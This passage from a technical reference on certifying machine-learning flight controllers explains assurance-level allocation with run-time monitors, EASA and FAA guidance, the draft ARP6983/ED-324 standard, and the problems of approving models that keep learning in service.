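ARP4754 allows developers to assign lower development assurance levels to some functions if several independent functions must go wrong together to cause a failure condition. When there are two such functions, the developer can choose how to assign the levels between them.

| Severity of the joint failure | One function alone | Two functions, first option | Two functions, second option |
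|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

In the landing example, a learned agent alone would need level A. With a monitor, a switch and a conventional backup controller added, a dangerous command reaches the elevator only if the agent issues it and this protection fails to stop it. Neither EASA's current guidance nor the draft industry standard for machine learning allows a learned agent at level B, so the protection needs level A and the agent level C. This agrees with ASTM F3269-21, under which the monitor, switch and backup need the level required for the agent's function.

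The engineers must then check what effect an error in each part could have by itself. If the agent issues a bad command at 300 metres and the backup abandons the landing, the analysts might grade the effect as major, which fits level C. If the same takeover at 10 metres could seriously injure people, they would grade it hazardous. An error in the agent alone could then have a hazardous effect even when the backup works, so the agent would need level B instead of C, and the allocation would fail. The company could respond by restricting the agent to the higher part of the approach.

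The allocation also depends on the agent and its protection being independent. They need different requirements and separate designs, so that one mistake is unlikely to defeat both. If they share an altimeter, a mistake in its software could cause the dangerous command and hide it from the monitor. The altimeter software then needs level A, regardless of the levels assigned to the agent and the monitor.

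Hardware failures require a separate calculation, because a level does not give a failure rate. Suppose the agent's computer produces a dangerous command through random failure once in 100,000 hours, and the protection fails silently at the same rate. If the aircraft checks the protection before every five-hour flight, the average chance that it has already failed is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The combined rate is

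$$10^{-5} \times 2.5 \times 10^{-5} = 2.5 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour},$$

which meets the target. With a check only every 100 hours, the rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit.

The drone swarm that Giacomossi and colleagues proposed resembles the first option for hazardous failures, with a monitor at level B and a complex planner at level D. However, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow developers to lower a learned component's level simply because it sits inside a larger system, and the component must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. This seems to rule out splitting one learned function into two networks and giving each a lower level, but it seems to allow a conventional monitor outside the learned component. A developer would still be wise to agree the allocation with EASA before building the system.

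### Europe's levels of AI

EASA also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels.

| AI level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a direct user or a link to decisions | Background sorting of sensor data |
| 1 | Assists a person who makes the decisions | Recommending a cruising altitude |
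| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Steering on a taxiway while a pilot can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing a drone with nobody watching |

These levels measure how much authority a system has. Design assurance levels depend instead on the consequences of failure, so a Level 1 system can still need a strict design assurance level if pilots cannot check its advice. Most of the agents in this reference would be at Level 2 or 3 because they choose and carry out control commands.

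EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can apply it to individual projects through special conditions. Its worked examples include Boeing's automatic taxiing system and a camera-based landing guidance system from the Swiss company Daedalean.

Robustness receives the most detailed treatment. Developers must test the model on independent data, show how it responds to noise and unusual conditions, and give a quantified limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs than on familiar ones. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that EASA asks for evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small cells and check the data and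 the model's stability in each. Six inputs with ten ranges each produce a million cells, and twelve produce a trillion, so the method quickly becomes impractical for a camera or a large set of sensors.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds a similar difficulty throughout the process, because EASA states what developers must achieve but no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. Developers can choose their own, but they can't easily predict whether their evidence will be enough.

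EASA is less prescriptive about monitoring and degraded operation. Issue 02 has a chapter on mitigating remaining risks and treats failure management as part of human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects extra safety measures where engineers can't fully explain a model's internal logic. It also expects developers to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, shifts in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also wants a clear plan for alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

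Ordinary safety assessment still determines how much redundancy a system needs, as it would for conventional software, and none of this guidance sets a required number of computers or models. A developer must therefore show how each safeguard contributes to a particular safety target, because adding a standard set of safeguards isn't enough to earn approval.

### The proposed European rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people.

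The specifications are general, so a second proposal has to connect them to the existing rules for each area of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, this work may change the rules on drone airspace, air traffic management, aerodromes and crew licensing, among others. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that it was still to come. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

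EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many of the flight agents described earlier, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, which helps only if the alert comes in time. With delegated oversight, an independent technical system supervises instead. This closely resembles run-time assurance and, like it, can help only with dangers that the supervising system can recognise.

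Proposed Issue 03 would also let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set minimum. A reduction from B to C would bring a system within the scope of the draft machine-learning standard, which covers no level above C. The rationale is that a collision-warning system that sometimes fails may still save more lives than no system. However, the developer would have to estimate both accidents prevented and accidents caused, and both numbers may be very uncertain before the system enters service. An EASA board would judge each claim of net safety benefit.

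### The delayed industry standard

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, is writing the machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The standard treats the learned models and the software that prepares their data as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. This unit has its own requirements and evidence, while the surrounding system continues to follow the existing standards.

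As presented to the FAA, the first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. Developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment assigns the learned component an assurance level above C. The committee treats sensors, processors, memory and data links as ordinary hardware that fails at random, so the redundancy calculations for conventional computers still apply to them.

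The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. In August 2025, it was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee next meets on 7 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, with a target of 30 June 2027, will examine what the standard leaves out, and a later issue of the standard is due to cover the method.

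Until then, the first issue will exclude most agents that learned to fly by trial and error. A developer might try to get around this by training a second network to imitate the agent from recorded examples, as the RAPTOR project did with 1,000 simulated quadcopter policies. The second network would have learned from labelled examples, but each label would be an action that an unverified policy chose, and the developer would still have to show that those actions were right.

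Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is concerned about whether the draft will arrive in time to support the European rules. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process more than the performance of the finished model. Reviewing the process and evaluating the finished model can each reveal problems that the other misses. A careful review of the training data can reveal that it contains no wet runways, which a test set with the same gap would not show. But a sound process can still produce a bad model, and only tests or proofs on the finished model can reveal that.

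### The FAA's project-by-project approach

EASA has started with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* builds on existing certification processes and adds new methods only where the old ones are clearly inadequate. The agency intends to begin with less critical functions and gain experience with lower-risk operations, such as drones and cargo flights. It also wants designers and developers to remain responsible, and warns against treating AI as a person.

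For new questions, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper, a document that records a certification problem and the agreed way to resolve it. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then support with evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as follows:

- **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
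- **Behaviour:** what the model does both inside and outside its operational design domain.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of its error in use.
- **Confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data covers the full range of valid inputs.

For a landing agent, a sensitivity requirement could limit the change in commanded pitch to half a degree when the measured height changes by one metre. The developer could prove that a small network meets this limit, or test whether a larger one does. Meeting the limit would not show that the pitch command was correct. A network that always commands full nose-down would meet it, because its sensitivity is zero. The six characteristics are therefore useful only in combination.

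A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), expresses less confidence in existing processes than the FAA's roadmap does. It covers work from 2021 to 2024, including an assessment of run-time assurance, and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

### What authorities have accepted so far

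The clearest precedent is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method for showing compliance, and the FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

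The agreement shows that a neural network can go through the existing US process, but it is little evidence that one could do so for flight control. The function is level D because it only gives advice, and the pilot remains the main safeguard. Conventional software at that level doesn't need detailed tracing or structural coverage either, so the network received no easier treatment, and the inability to trace requirements to weights matters much less. Approval of a method of compliance also doesn't show that the network has been safe in service.

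Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview lists guidance, research and proposed rules but names no approved product, and it reports that the industry is exploring aircrew assistance. Kairós Aeroespacial showed a cockpit assistant at EASA's conference that month, and AVweb quotes the company as saying that the pilot "remains the decision-maker".

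NASA's F-15 and the Cessna Citation, both research aircraft, flew with learned controllers that adapted in the air, but these flights were experiments with test crews and special protections. Permission for such a flight does not establish that the same controller is acceptable for carrying passengers. Auto GCAS is a precedent for automatic takeover but not for approving a learned policy.

### A neural controller under military criteria

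US military aircraft follow a separate handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which lists airworthiness criteria and, for each one, a standard to meet and a way to show compliance. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues used it to build an assurance case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, for a neural controller with an action filter. They chose this design because the controller alone might be impossible to certify under the handbook, especially if it kept learning.

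The handbook's criteria were written without filters that correct individual commands in mind, so the case has to show that a filter meets their intent. The case's central claim is that the aircraft stays within its safety limits whatever the neural controller commands. This claim depends on those described earlier about the barrier functions, the aircraft model and conflicts between limits, and on a further claim that the filter runs correctly and on time. Mathematical proofs support some of these claims, while others need flight data and measurements.

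During the Guardrails flights, the modified F-16 briefly exceeded the load-factor limit. In an assurance case, this would count against the claim that the model was accurate, even if the mathematical proof were correct. The developer could respond with a better model or a stricter command limit, and would then have to repeat the relevant tests.

The argument also covers only hazards that have been expressed as limits for the filter to enforce. A barrier function can keep an aircraft above a minimum height, but that doesn't show that the agent will choose the right runway or save enough fuel for another landing attempt. The filter's sensors and processor need their own safety evidence. The argument therefore provides a useful structure for certification, but most of the evidence has to come from the particular aircraft being certified.

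### Whether run-time protection can replace evidence about the model

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that authorities should concentrate on the parts they can verify. If the monitor and backup work for every command the agent could issue, the aircraft stays safe even if the agent is badly trained. Developers can then focus on a small amount of conventional software. They can also update the agent without repeating the whole certification, which is a purpose of ASTM F3269-21.

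No real protection works for every command in every situation. Suppose it fails to stop one dangerous command in 100,000. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the agent may issue a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours. If it does so once in ten hours, the system's failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 1,000 times the target. The developer therefore needs evidence about how often the agent issues dangerous commands. By the earlier calculation, about 30,000 representative hours without one would be enough, compared with 3 billion for an unprotected agent.

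Proofs can also provide evidence about the model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used the Reluplex tool to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Such proofs are practical when the network is small and its inputs have clear meanings, such as distance and speed. For a network that reads camera images, nobody has a precise definition of every image that contains a runway, so there is often no complete property to prove.

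The allocation rules take a middle position. In the landing example, a strong monitor can reduce the agent's level from A to C, but cannot exempt the agent entirely. This seems right for functions in which a takeover is risky. But when a small drone can land immediately in an empty field, the agent's quality mainly affects whether the drone completes its task, so an authority has good reason to accept much less evidence about the model.

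### Models that keep learning after approval

Both authorities currently prefer models that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and plans to approve learned AI first. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard also excludes adaptive models. With fixed weights, every aircraft flies the policy the developer tested, and investigators can reproduce its decisions after an accident.

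Advocates of adaptive control reasonably reply that a fixed policy may be more dangerous than an adaptive one after damage that training did not cover, and that a run-time monitor can limit what an adaptive policy does, as in ASTM's example of an autopilot that keeps learning. If the safety argument doesn't depend on any assumption about the agent's commands, it remains valid when the agent changes.

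In practice, most safety arguments do make such assumptions. If the agent has needed its backup once in 10,000 hours, that record no longer applies after the weights change. If 300 aircraft each update their own policy once a day, the fleet produces about 110,000 versions a year, more than any authority could review individually. The roll oscillations in NASA's F-15 tests show that differences between versions can matter.

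Developers can instead collect data in service, retrain the policy on the ground and release the same new version to every aircraft. Before the release, the new policy can calculate commands in the background without controlling anything, which *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls "shadow operations". This shows how often the new policy disagrees with the old one in real conditions, but not what would have happened next if the new policy had been in control, because the aircraft followed the old policy's commands. Developers still need simulations and flight tests to find that out. They also need to review again any evidence that depended on the old weights.
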